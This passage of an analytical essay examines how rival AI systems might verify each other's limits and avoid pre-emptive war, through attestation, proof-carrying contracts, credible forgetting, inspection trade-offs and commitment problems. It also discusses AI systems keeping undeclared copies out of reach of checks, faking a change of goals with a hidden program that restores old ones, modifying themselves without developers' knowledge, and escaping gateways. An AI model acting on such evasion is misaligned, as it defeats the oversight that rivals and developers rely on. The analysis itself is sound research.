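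Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working example of attestation for an AI agent. Their agent answers messages on Telegram, a chat service, and a filter called a guardrail checks its answers. Users can ask for a signed report as proof that the filter ran. The researchers altered the filter's code, the report or the agent's answer in 210 trials, and verification detected the change every time. Answering and filtering took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and producing a report took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18 times as much as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

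The agent's own instructions stayed secret, so a rival could verify a filter on a system's actions without seeing how the system works. But the language model ran on an outside company's servers, so the proof covered the filter but not the model. In one test, the filter recognised only 54% of unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn against mistaking their proof for a proof of safety.

A matching fingerprint is useful only if B knows what the program does. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that attestation for AI agents should cover their capabilities as well as their hardware. Nobody can yet determine these from a model's weights, but a rival that was sure which model it faced could still predict some of its behaviour, as Chupilkin's experiment suggested. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a technique for attesting that a particular model produced a particular output. Attesting A's weights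 and instructions together could let B compare A with its record in earlier encounters, though that record might not predict what A would do when much more was at stake.

Another approach is to attest behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for shared supercomputers that checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. The system also looks for patterns across several agents, because actions that look harmless individually may be harmful in combination.

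### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes checking an agent's actions before they happen. The two parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the agent works inside a closed environment called the Airlock. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, for instance to send a file or make a payment, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is valid.

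The proof must show that the contract would hold during and after the action, whatever the tool does within the limits of its description and whatever is true of the things the agent can't see.

Suppose a contract limits a system to 1,000 chip-hours of computing. The system has used 960 and asks to run a job of 40. According to the tool's description, jobs can overrun by up to 10%, so this one might use 44 and bring the total to 1,004. The system cannot prove that the job will stay within the limit, so the job does not run, even though it might not have overrun. A job of 36 could use at most 39.6, so the system can prove that it fits.

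The agent finds the proof, which can be hard, so that the checker only has to verify it, which is easy. The checker doesn't need to know the agent's aims. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking without detecting the conflict of interest, because the contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 and the hotel has no rating yet.

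Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's rules hold at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever the agent tries. Nobody has to read the agent's weights or simulate it, which avoids a large part of the difficulty described in the last section. The result rests on seven assumptions, which the theorem does not establish for any actual system. These six are the most relevant to rivals:

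| Assumption | What it would require of a promise not to attack |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It never accepts a false proof |
| The tool descriptions are complete | A tool for sending messages can do nothing that its description leaves out |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Both sides trust the hardware that attests its software |
| The records match the world | If the log shows no contact with the rival's servers, there was none |
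| The rules express what the parties meant | The contract's definition of an attack covers what the rival fears |
| The agent is isolated | The agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock |

An attack would be hard to define, since even peaceful systems may disagree about what counts as one. For questions that no formula can settle, the parties can appoint an "expert" in advance, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdicts as final. But Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the way someone presents the evidence could influence the expert.

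The isolation assumption is the most difficult for rivals. The contract binds the agent inside the Airlock, but not another copy of the same model running elsewhere. A customer who hires an agent to book a trip may not care about other copies, because the Airlock holds the passport and the money. But a rival's servers are connected to the outside world, so any copy might reach them. The rival could put some of its assets behind an Airlock, but not everything it depends on.

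### Forgetting in front of witnesses

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers limits on what a system remembers, using the example of an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and that others can watch someone take. People have no such pill, but an AI agent could run inside protected hardware that deletes what the agent learned once its task is done. Attestation would show the other side that the program includes this deletion.

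Forgetting can benefit the party that forgets. In one example, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at some amount between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the seller doesn't know which. If the seller remembers the first day, a customer who buys then will face a higher price on the second, so some customers choose not to buy on the first day. The seller's best plan then earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A seller who is certain to forget charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

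Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to countries that can't show their strength without revealing their secrets, like the one in the last section that refused inspection to protect its weak point. Each country could send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals would negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither country could use the information in an attack. Two AI systems could do this by sending copies of themselves as inspectors.

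This works only if the inspector's copy is the only one that sees the secret. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that a software agent could keep hidden copies of information unless technology prevents it. Protected hardware can prevent hidden copying of information processed inside it, but researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware. The hardware also can't erase what a rival has learned by other means.

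### What exists today

| Method | What exists | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Commercial products from several chip makers and cloud providers | Companies use it for individual machines; Jin and colleagues tested a chat agent on one cloud server |
| Credible forgetting | The necessary hardware and some simple applications, such as letting an assistant use an account without seeing all of it | Individual accounts; the generals are a thought experiment |
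| Proof-carrying contracts | Definitions, code, and proofs that a computer has checked | One agent under one contract, without a practical evaluation |
| Checks on whole data centres | Detailed proposals and some of the parts | Nobody has built or stress-tested many of the technologies, according to Baker and colleagues |

Protected hardware is now fast enough for large models. Schlegel and Sun cite a benchmark in which protection reduced the performance of Nvidia's Hopper chips by less than 7%. But the methods have mostly been aimed at customers, auditors and business partners, and none of this evidence comes from two systems that each faced a possible attack by the other.

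### How far clean checks can lower suspicion

Suppose 10% of rivals are hostile, every hostile rival secretly violates its declared limit, and every peaceful one respects it. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of hidden violations and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 rivals, 100 are hostile, and the check catches 80 of them. The 920 that pass include 20 hostile ones, so a rival that passes has about a 2% chance of being hostile. A second, independent and equally accurate check leaves 4 hostile rivals among 904, or about 0.4%.

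Now suppose half of the hostile rivals keep an undeclared copy that no check reaches and respect the limit everywhere else. Those 50 always pass, so even if the checks eventually catch every other hostile rival, 50 of the 950 rivals that pass will be hostile.

| Clean checks | Chance of hostility if checks can reach every copy | Chance of hostility if half of hostile rivals keep a copy out of reach |
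|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Two | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Any number | Approaches zero | Never below 5.3% |

More generally, let *h* be the share of rivals that are hostile and *u* the share of hostile rivals with a copy that no check reaches. However many checks a rival passes, the chance that it is hostile stays above

*hu*/(*hu* + 1 − *h*).

Better checks on declared machines do not by themselves change this minimum. If *u* fell from a half to a tenth, the minimum would drop from 5.3% to 1.1%. But *u* might rise as checks improved, because hostile rivals would have more reason to keep something undeclared. If every hostile rival kept something undeclared, passing a check would be no evidence of peaceful intent.

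Whether a 5% chance of hostility is low enough depends on how often first strikes succeed. In *Dark Forest Theory*, if strikes succeed 95% of the time, a peaceful party attacks when the chance that its rival is hostile is above 5%, so every peaceful party would strike if 10% of rivals were hostile. One clean check on each side would lower that chance to 2.2% and make mutual restraint possible, provided the checks reached every copy. If half of hostile rivals had undeclared copies, no number of clean checks would be enough. If strikes succeeded only 70% of the time, the threshold would be 30%, and undeclared copies would matter much less.

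Checks that find nothing wrong also do little to reduce the fear that a peaceful rival will attack out of nervousness. If they lower the share of hostile rivals from 10% to 2%, the success rate above which striking is risk-dominant in Ou's model rises only from 45% to 49%. A verified limit that makes strikes less likely to succeed would do more for peace than further evidence about who is hostile.

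The size of *u* is unclear. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a hidden facility with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It notes that this analysis does not establish the smallest facility they could detect, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. An undeclared copy of one model might need far less hardware than 10,000 H100s.

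The example also assumes, optimistically, that the checks share no weaknesses and raise no false alarms. If two checks relied on the same chip supplier, for example, and the second caught only half of the violations that the first had missed, the chance of hostility after passing both would be 1.1% rather than 0.4%. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of peaceful systems, 36% of the systems that failed a first check would be peaceful. Over ten independent checks, a peaceful system would have a 40% chance of failing at least once, so rivals would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a failed check.

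A check that finds no violation also becomes less reassuring over time, because a secret project can advance faster as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause in AI development.

### What an inspection gives away

Evidence that a system respects a limit can also show a rival where to strike. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that has to reveal where its military bases are to prove that they hold no weapons of a certain kind, which makes the bases possible targets in a later war. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

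Even a peaceful system can face a close decision about whether to accept inspection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival will strike: a 10% chance that it is hostile and a 10% chance that it is peaceful but nervous enough to attack. Strikes succeed 70% of the time, so the system's risk of destruction is 14%. If an inspection would expose weaknesses that raise the success rate to 90% but would also reassure a peaceful rival enough that it would not attack, the risk falls to 9%, and the system should accept.

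If only 2% of rivals are peaceful but nervous, inspection would raise the risk from 8.4% to 9%. This would happen even if inspection reassured every peaceful rival, because a hostile rival would use what it learned. A peaceful system therefore has more reason to accept inspection when it fears a misunderstanding than when it fears a hostile rival.

Planning can reduce how much an inspection reveals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors at a data centre do not see military secrets. This is easier to arrange before the data centre is built. Similarly, if an AI system can keep the program that enforces a limit separate from the code that runs its defences, it could let a rival inspect that program without revealing the defences.

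An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, warns that AI may be a harder case than nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are equally strong and both vulnerable. If an AI race could give the winner a lasting monopoly, there might be no such balance, and each side would have more to lose by revealing a weakness.

### Why a weak party may refuse inspection

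Nobody can compel AI systems with different operators to accept inspection if the systems have no common authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes open environments of this kind, where agents interact over public infrastructure and many controls are beyond any single organisation's reach. A system can then refuse inspection, and its rival has to decide what the refusal means.

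Refusing inspection may be a way to hide weakness. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big country facing a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction. By refusing inspections, the small country keeps the big one uncertain. This uncertainty can partly replace actual weapons, so allowing the small country to refuse can reduce its incentive to acquire them and limit their spread.

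Uncertainty can protect a system that has no means of retaliation. Suppose a stronger rival would gain 4 by attacking an unarmed system and lose 10 by attacking an armed one. If an inspection proves that the system is unarmed, the rival attacks. If the system refuses inspection and the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that it is armed, the rival would lose 1.6 on average by attacking, so it holds back. This works only if armed systems sometimes refuse too, perhaps because a rival that saw their weapons could prepare for them. If every armed system accepted inspection, the rival could infer that any system that refused was unarmed.

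Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity about weapons can hurt a small country because it does not always prevent an attack. A rival that fears an AI system's suspected weapons more than it wants the system's resources might attack to destroy weapons that don't exist.

The big country can also use cheap talk in this setting. A tough message can lead to inspections when the big country values them most, but it must also make the small country more likely to arm. Without that drawback, the big country would always send a tough message, and the message would carry no information. An AI system that demanded inspections from every rival would likewise reveal little about which rivals worried it most, and it might frighten some of them into arming.

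A rival should therefore not treat every refusal as proof of hostility. Suppose 10% of systems are hostile and all of them refuse, along with a third of the peaceful ones. A system that refuses then has a 25% chance of being hostile, up from 10% but still below the 30% threshold in the example where strikes succeed 70% of the time. Refusal becomes stronger evidence of hostility as more of the peaceful systems accept inspection. If only a tenth of them refused, the chance would be 53%, and refusing would be dangerous.

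### Disclosing only the fact in question

A system might be more willing to accept a check that revealed only whether it respects a limit. Such a check could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic tool that shows a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a system could prove that its code never contacts certain addresses while keeping the code secret.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such a proof concerns a fixed piece of code and does not show that a live agent is running it. Attestation does show that a machine is running a program with a certain fingerprint, but someone who has never seen the program can't tell what it does.

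The survey describes how a system can show a rival that it is running code that passed an audit, without revealing the code. An auditor examines the code inside protected hardware and issues a verdict tied to the code's fingerprint. The system then uses attestation to show that the code it is running has the same fingerprint.

An audit of an AI system's limits can reassure a rival only if both sides trust the audit. The auditor could be a program that both sides have read and that deletes everything except its verdict. It would work best on precise questions, such as whether a gateway blocks a list of addresses. No audit can yet establish from a model's weights that the model will never attack.

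Even a proof that reveals only one fact about a system can hurt it if that fact is a weakness. A system that survives because rivals suspect it has weapons can't prove that it has none without losing that protection. It might do better to prove something narrower, such as that it has no hidden access to the rival's network, while leaving open whether it could retaliate after an attack. That would reduce the rival's fear of a first strike without encouraging the rival to strike first.

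Undeclared copies are the hardest case for confidential checks. A proof about one machine reveals nothing about any other, so it can't lower the 5% minimum in the earlier example. To lower it, a rival would have to search places the system has not declared, through intelligence work, informants or broad access to its operator's networks. That search would also reveal much more than whether an undeclared copy exists, so a peaceful system has most reason to withhold the evidence its rival needs most.

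## Does reassurance last when capabilities change quickly?

Even a perfect inspection would show only what a system was like on the day of the inspection. If the system will be much stronger next year, its rival has to predict how the system will behave then, and even a completely honest account of its present intentions may not be enough to do that.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) develops Fearon's 1995 argument that a side expecting to fall behind may attack while it is still ahead, even if neither side is hiding anything and both would prefer a settlement. Weak neighbours are frightening in Liu's novel for the same reason, since a technological explosion could put them ahead.

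### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Suppose two systems compete for a prize, such as the use of a large data centre, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. In the first period, one system (the leader) would win a war with probability 0.8. The winner would keep the prize for both periods, and fighting would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.2, so attacking is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to the leader. By the second period, the other system (the riser) has overtaken the leader, whose chance of winning a war has fallen to 0.1. A war would then reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

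To avoid an attack, the riser could let the leader have the whole prize in the first period. But in the second period the riser could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will concede at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the leader, which is less than it would get by attacking at once.

The attack is wasteful because both systems would do better if the riser could bind itself to concede 0.5 in the second period. Peace would then be worth up to 1.5 to the leader. The riser would keep 0.5, while an attack would leave it with 0.4 on average, even before its own costs. An ordinary promise can't secure this outcome, even if the riser means it and the leader knows that, because the choice in the second period will be made by a stronger system that gains 0.3 by breaking the promise.

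A smaller shift in power would not cause the problem:

| Leader's chance of winning in the second period | Most the riser will concede then | Most that peace is worth to the leader | Does the leader attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | 1.9 | No |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.6 | No |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.4 | Indifferent |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 | Yes |

Powell shows more generally that bargaining must fail if a side's power, measured by what it could secure by fighting, rises from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. If a war in the first period would also cost the riser 0.2, the riser could secure 0.2 by fighting then and 0.8 by fighting later, a rise of 0.6. Peace saves the two sides only 0.4, the total cost of the war. The rise exceeds this saving by 0.2, which is the gap between 1.4 and 1.2.

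### When honest talk brings war closer

A truthful announcement can even cause the attack. Suppose the leader thinks there is only a 50% chance that the riser will overtake it, and that otherwise nothing will change. Peace is then worth up to 1.55 to the leader, the average of 1.9 (no change) and 1.2 (overtaken), so it waits. If the riser truthfully announces that its upgrade is certain, peace is worth at most 1.2 and the leader attacks. A peaceful riser therefore has reason to hide its progress, which gives the leader reason to doubt any report that progress is slow.

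Powell makes a similar point about Britain in the 1930s. Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it made repeated concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War came as Britain grew more confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede. Better information made war more likely in this case, whereas in many models war results from missing information.

Negotiating can also shift power, because a side that negotiates gives up the advantage of striking first and may let its opponent take it. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides are patient, bargaining breaks down when striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Faster communication doesn't remove this danger for AI systems, because an attack can arrive as quickly as a reply.

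Concessions cause trouble when they strengthen the recipient, as a transfer of chips would. Powell reports Fearon's result that such concessions need not lead to war if each small one shifts the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that shifts it a great deal at once. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, Powell finds that the balance must shift by at least 25 percentage points at once to make fighting certain. A few more chips would rarely shift it that much, but they might if they allowed a rival to train a far more capable model.

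Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes a dispute between AI systems and people over whether the systems may improve themselves. Any compromise that allows some improvement also allows some shift in power. The same would be true of an agreement between two AI systems.

### Which version made the promise?

In Powell's model, the rising side becomes stronger but keeps the same aims. Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims can also change, because new people take office and those already there change their minds. A signal that would be credible if the sender's aims were fixed may then fail to reassure. They add that overwhelming power might itself make a government more aggressive, and that rivals may expect this because no government has ever held so much power.

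An AI system's aims could change faster and more completely than a government's. A developer can retrain the system, give it new instructions or replace it with another model, and a system able to modify itself might do so without the developer's knowledge. Suppose a rival is certain that a system is peaceful today but thinks each monthly update has a 2% chance of making it permanently hostile. The rival should put the chance of hostility at 22% after a year and just over 30% after 18 months, which passes the threshold for attack in the *Dark Forest Theory* example where strikes succeed 70% of the time.

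Whether a promise survives an update depends on what it is attached to:

| What carries the promise | Does it survive an update? | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own goals | Only if the update preserves them | Retraining can change them unintentionally |
| A written specification that the developer uses to train every version | Yes, until someone rewrites it | Training may not produce the specified behaviour |
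| The developer's word | Yes | The developer may change its mind or lose control of the system |
| A gateway that limits whatever runs behind it | Yes | A more capable version may find a way around it |
| A deposit with a third party | Yes | A more capable version may seize it, or no longer need it |

Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that define how their AI systems should behave. Institutional rules could make those passages hard to remove. They regard this as a signal rather than a guarantee, because nobody can yet make AI systems follow specifications reliably.

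The restraints in the last two rows of the table don't depend on which version is running, so they come closest to binding a successor. But both were sized for the weaker system that accepted them, and a deposit that deterred that system may be too small to deter a stronger one.

Remote attestation would at least alert a rival to an update, because the software's fingerprint would change. But it wouldn't show whether the change mattered, and a developer that updated its system every week would trigger an alert every week. The rival couldn't safely ignore these alerts, because a test of the original model is no evidence about an altered one. As Patell and Guest note, anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

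### How quickly does an inspection go out of date?

If a system's capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly inspections. The effect on the risk of war depends on what has doubled. Goldstein cites scaling laws, which relate the accuracy of a language model's predictions to the data and computing power used to train it, and benchmarks, which measure the share of test questions a model answers correctly. He warns that there is no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a conflict. He also cites research in which larger models could suddenly do tasks that smaller models couldn't do at all, so a smooth trend in one measure may hide a jump in another.

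A model of arms races helps show how often inspections would be needed. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) considers two equal states that can each add one unit of arms per period. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as its victim. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, both build until neither could reach that ratio by adding one unit while the other added none. With *m* = 2, they stop at two units each, because three against two is not enough to win.

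In this model, larger arsenals can make up for poor monitoring. If each side could secretly add four units before the other reacted, five units each would be enough for stability, since nine against five is less than double. This doesn't work for capabilities that grow by multiplication. A system that secretly doubles its strength becomes twice as strong as an equal rival, whether both started with two units or two thousand.

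The interval between inspections then has to be short enough to catch the growth in time. Suppose two systems start out equal and one doubles its strength every four months:

| Advantage needed for a successful attack | Time to reach it if the other system stands still | Time to reach it if the other system doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 months | 7 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 12 months |
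| 3 times | 6.3 months | 19 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 36 months |

If one system doubled in strength every four months while its rival stood still, a yearly inspection would therefore come too late unless an attack needed more than an eightfold advantage. If both doubled at that rate, neither would gain an advantage. The table assumes that strength is a single measurable quantity, which Goldstein's warning makes doubtful, and it allows no time to respond to what an inspection finds.

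### Renewing promises and limiting growth

Rivals could repeat their assurances as often as they change. Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy partly for this reason, because regular contact gives evidence that a state's aims have not changed. Two AI systems could go further and repeat costly signals or inspections after every update. That would help them detect a change of aims, but it would not slow the shift in power. In the two-period example, the riser could truthfully renew its promise every day, but it would still concede no more than 0.2 once it was ahead.

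Slower growth would help more. Suppose the prize lasts for four periods and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 for every remaining period. Attacking at the start is then worth 2.8 to the leader. If the leader's chance of winning falls from 80% to 10% after the first period, peace is worth at most 1.6. If it falls instead to 55%, then 35%, then 10%, peace can be worth up to 2.9, so the leader has no need to attack. The riser ends up just as strong, but the leader gets more of the prize in the meantime.

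The riser could also agree to stop short of its full strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that in a two-period model where everyone knows everything, war never occurs if states can negotiate over the sources of their power as well as the prize. In the original example, the riser could limit its growth so that the leader kept a 40% chance of winning in the second period. Fighting would then get the riser only 0.5, so it would concede the other 0.5 even without a binding promise about the prize.

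Chadefaux's historical examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was rich enough to outbuild the British navy, which alarmed Britain. The treaty limited the fleets of five countries and involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, West Germany and their partners went further and put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority's monitoring would give early warning of rearmament, though it could not physically prevent it. For AI systems, the nearest equivalents of coal and steel are probably chips and electricity.

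These cases show that states bargain over power, but not that they would otherwise have gone to war. Chadefaux acknowledges the objection that states almost never attack to prevent an attack they expect, and replies that successful bargaining may be the reason. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a war that never happened leaves little evidence of what prevented it.

Limits on growth may be harder to agree on for AI than for battleships. Chadefaux notes that states typically cannot hand over knowledge or experience, though he thinks material resources still limit what states can do with them. A developer that discovers a better training method can't unlearn it, and may be able to get far more out of the same number of chips. A cap on chips would therefore have to become stricter as methods improved, and the rivals would have to keep renegotiating it.

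Limiting power can also mean giving up income. Chadefaux suggests that China might refuse to slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. AI systems likewise earn money with the chips and skills that make them dangerous. In the example, where a war in the first period would leave the riser with 0.2, the riser would accept the limit only if the lost growth reduced its payoff by less than 0.3.

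The riser must also care about the future. Chadefaux finds that when the prize is a source of power, bargaining can fail if the riser values the future less than the leader does. A system that expects its developer to retire it soon might value the future less, because it would have to make the concessions while its successor would benefit from the peace.

### Can a system change its own goals to keep a promise?

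A system able to rewrite its goals could make itself want to keep its word. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an artificial general intelligence might do this even if it cared only about its original goal. It would need to expect others to treat it better afterwards, and they would have to be able to see the change.

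In the example, the riser gains 0.3 in the second period by breaking a promise to concede 0.5. If it gave itself a dislike of breaking promises that outweighed this gain, it would prefer to keep its word. The leader would then no longer attack, and the riser would end up with 0.5, which is more than a war would have left it. So the change would be worthwhile even by the riser's old goals.

The system would do better still if it could fake the change. Miller and colleagues describe one way, in which the system makes a real change but hides a program that later restores its old goals. The altered system would not want to change back, so it would have to search itself for such a program, and neither it nor its rivals could be sure the search would find one.

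A later change that the system makes willingly could also undo the promise. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a system that values only paperclips allies with one that values only thumbtacks, and each adopts both goals equally. A third, more powerful system that hates paperclips then threatens them with war. The two allies agree to adopt its goals because, by their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first system now opposes its original goal, although each step seemed worthwhile at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could guard against this by refusing any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its earlier goals. That would protect the system's original interests, but not necessarily the promise it made to its ally.

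The ability to change goals also weakens reputation as a reason to keep promises. A system that can visibly make itself trustworthy after breaking a promise loses less by breaking it. As with education in Spence's example, a system that declined to make a visible change would look suspicious.

All of this requires rivals to see a system's goals, which nobody can yet read reliably from a model's weights. It also requires the system to control its own future. If its developer can retrain it next month, rivals also need a commitment from the developer.

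### Could the rivals build a successor together?

Clifton describes a more radical solution, in which the rivals build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example, the new system would give the leader the whole prize in the first period and half of it in the second. The deal would not depend on the riser keeping its promise, because the riser would no longer control the prize.

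The successor would need enough power to enforce the treaty against both of its makers. If the riser kept its own means of attack, it could fight the successor in the second period just as it could have fought the leader. Both sides would therefore have to hand over or disable their weapons, along with any copies of themselves that could rebuild those weapons. A side that disarmed first would be open to attack until the other disarmed too.

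Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not built a secret loyalty into the successor, although the leader could tolerate some risk of this. If the successor would secretly give everything to the riser in the second period, peace would be worth 1 to the leader, compared with 1.5 if the successor was sound. Attacking is worth 1.4, so the leader should accept the plan if it thinks the chance of a secret loyalty is below 20%. If attacking were worth 1.48, the limit would be 4%.

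Like its makers, the successor would face the question of whether its own updates would preserve its goal. Patell and Guest discuss this problem for states that want to guarantee the behaviour of future AI systems. One possible answer is for each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult and warn that it could be dangerous even if it worked. People may need to correct a system's goals after an accident, and a method that preserves good principles forever could also preserve bad ones. Governments and developers might also refuse to hand control to a system that none of them could later overrule.

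### Will these tools arrive in time?

Rival systems may be able to attack before they can inspect each other or build a successor, as the section on readable code explained. The two-period example shows why waiting for better tools may not work. The leader has to decide in the first period, when its advantage is greatest, so a method of binding the riser that arrives in the second period is too late.

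Goldstein considers fast shifts especially dangerous because they leave less time to find allies or reach an accommodation. His paper is about war between AI systems and humanity, and he expects the AI side to keep gaining as developers add data and computing power and AI systems help improve their successors. He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve other AI systems.

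Rivalry between two AI systems may be less one-sided. If both improve at similar rates, neither has much reason to fear the future. Evenly matched systems also have less to gain from an immediate war. In the example, attacking in the first period is worth only 0.8 to a system with an even chance of winning. Peace could be worth as much as 1.1, even to a system that expected to have no chance of winning later, provided its rival let it have the whole prize until then. If the prize lasted more than three periods, however, such a system would do better to attack.

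Two systems that grow by similar amounts over a year can still have large gaps between them during that year. Suppose two equally strong systems each have one release a year that makes them eight times stronger, and their releases are six months apart. For half of every year, one system is eight times as strong as the other. Developers could reduce this danger by releasing smaller improvements more often or by coordinating their release dates.

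Equal rivals may also fight to avoid the cost of staying equal. In Fearon's arms race model, two equal states may go to war at the outset if arming to a stable level would cost too much. Powell describes a related case in which a state attacks because deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In the two-period example, evenly matched systems that split the prize would each get 1 from peace, minus their defence spending. If the winner of a war no longer needed defences, war would be the better choice once defence cost each system more than 0.1 per period.

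The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that rival AI systems without enforceable commitments could keep losing resources to arms races, even when none has a decisive advantage. Verified limits on both sides' weapons could reduce these losses, and they might not have to be permanent. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up or gain some other advantage, in which case restraint only has to last until then.
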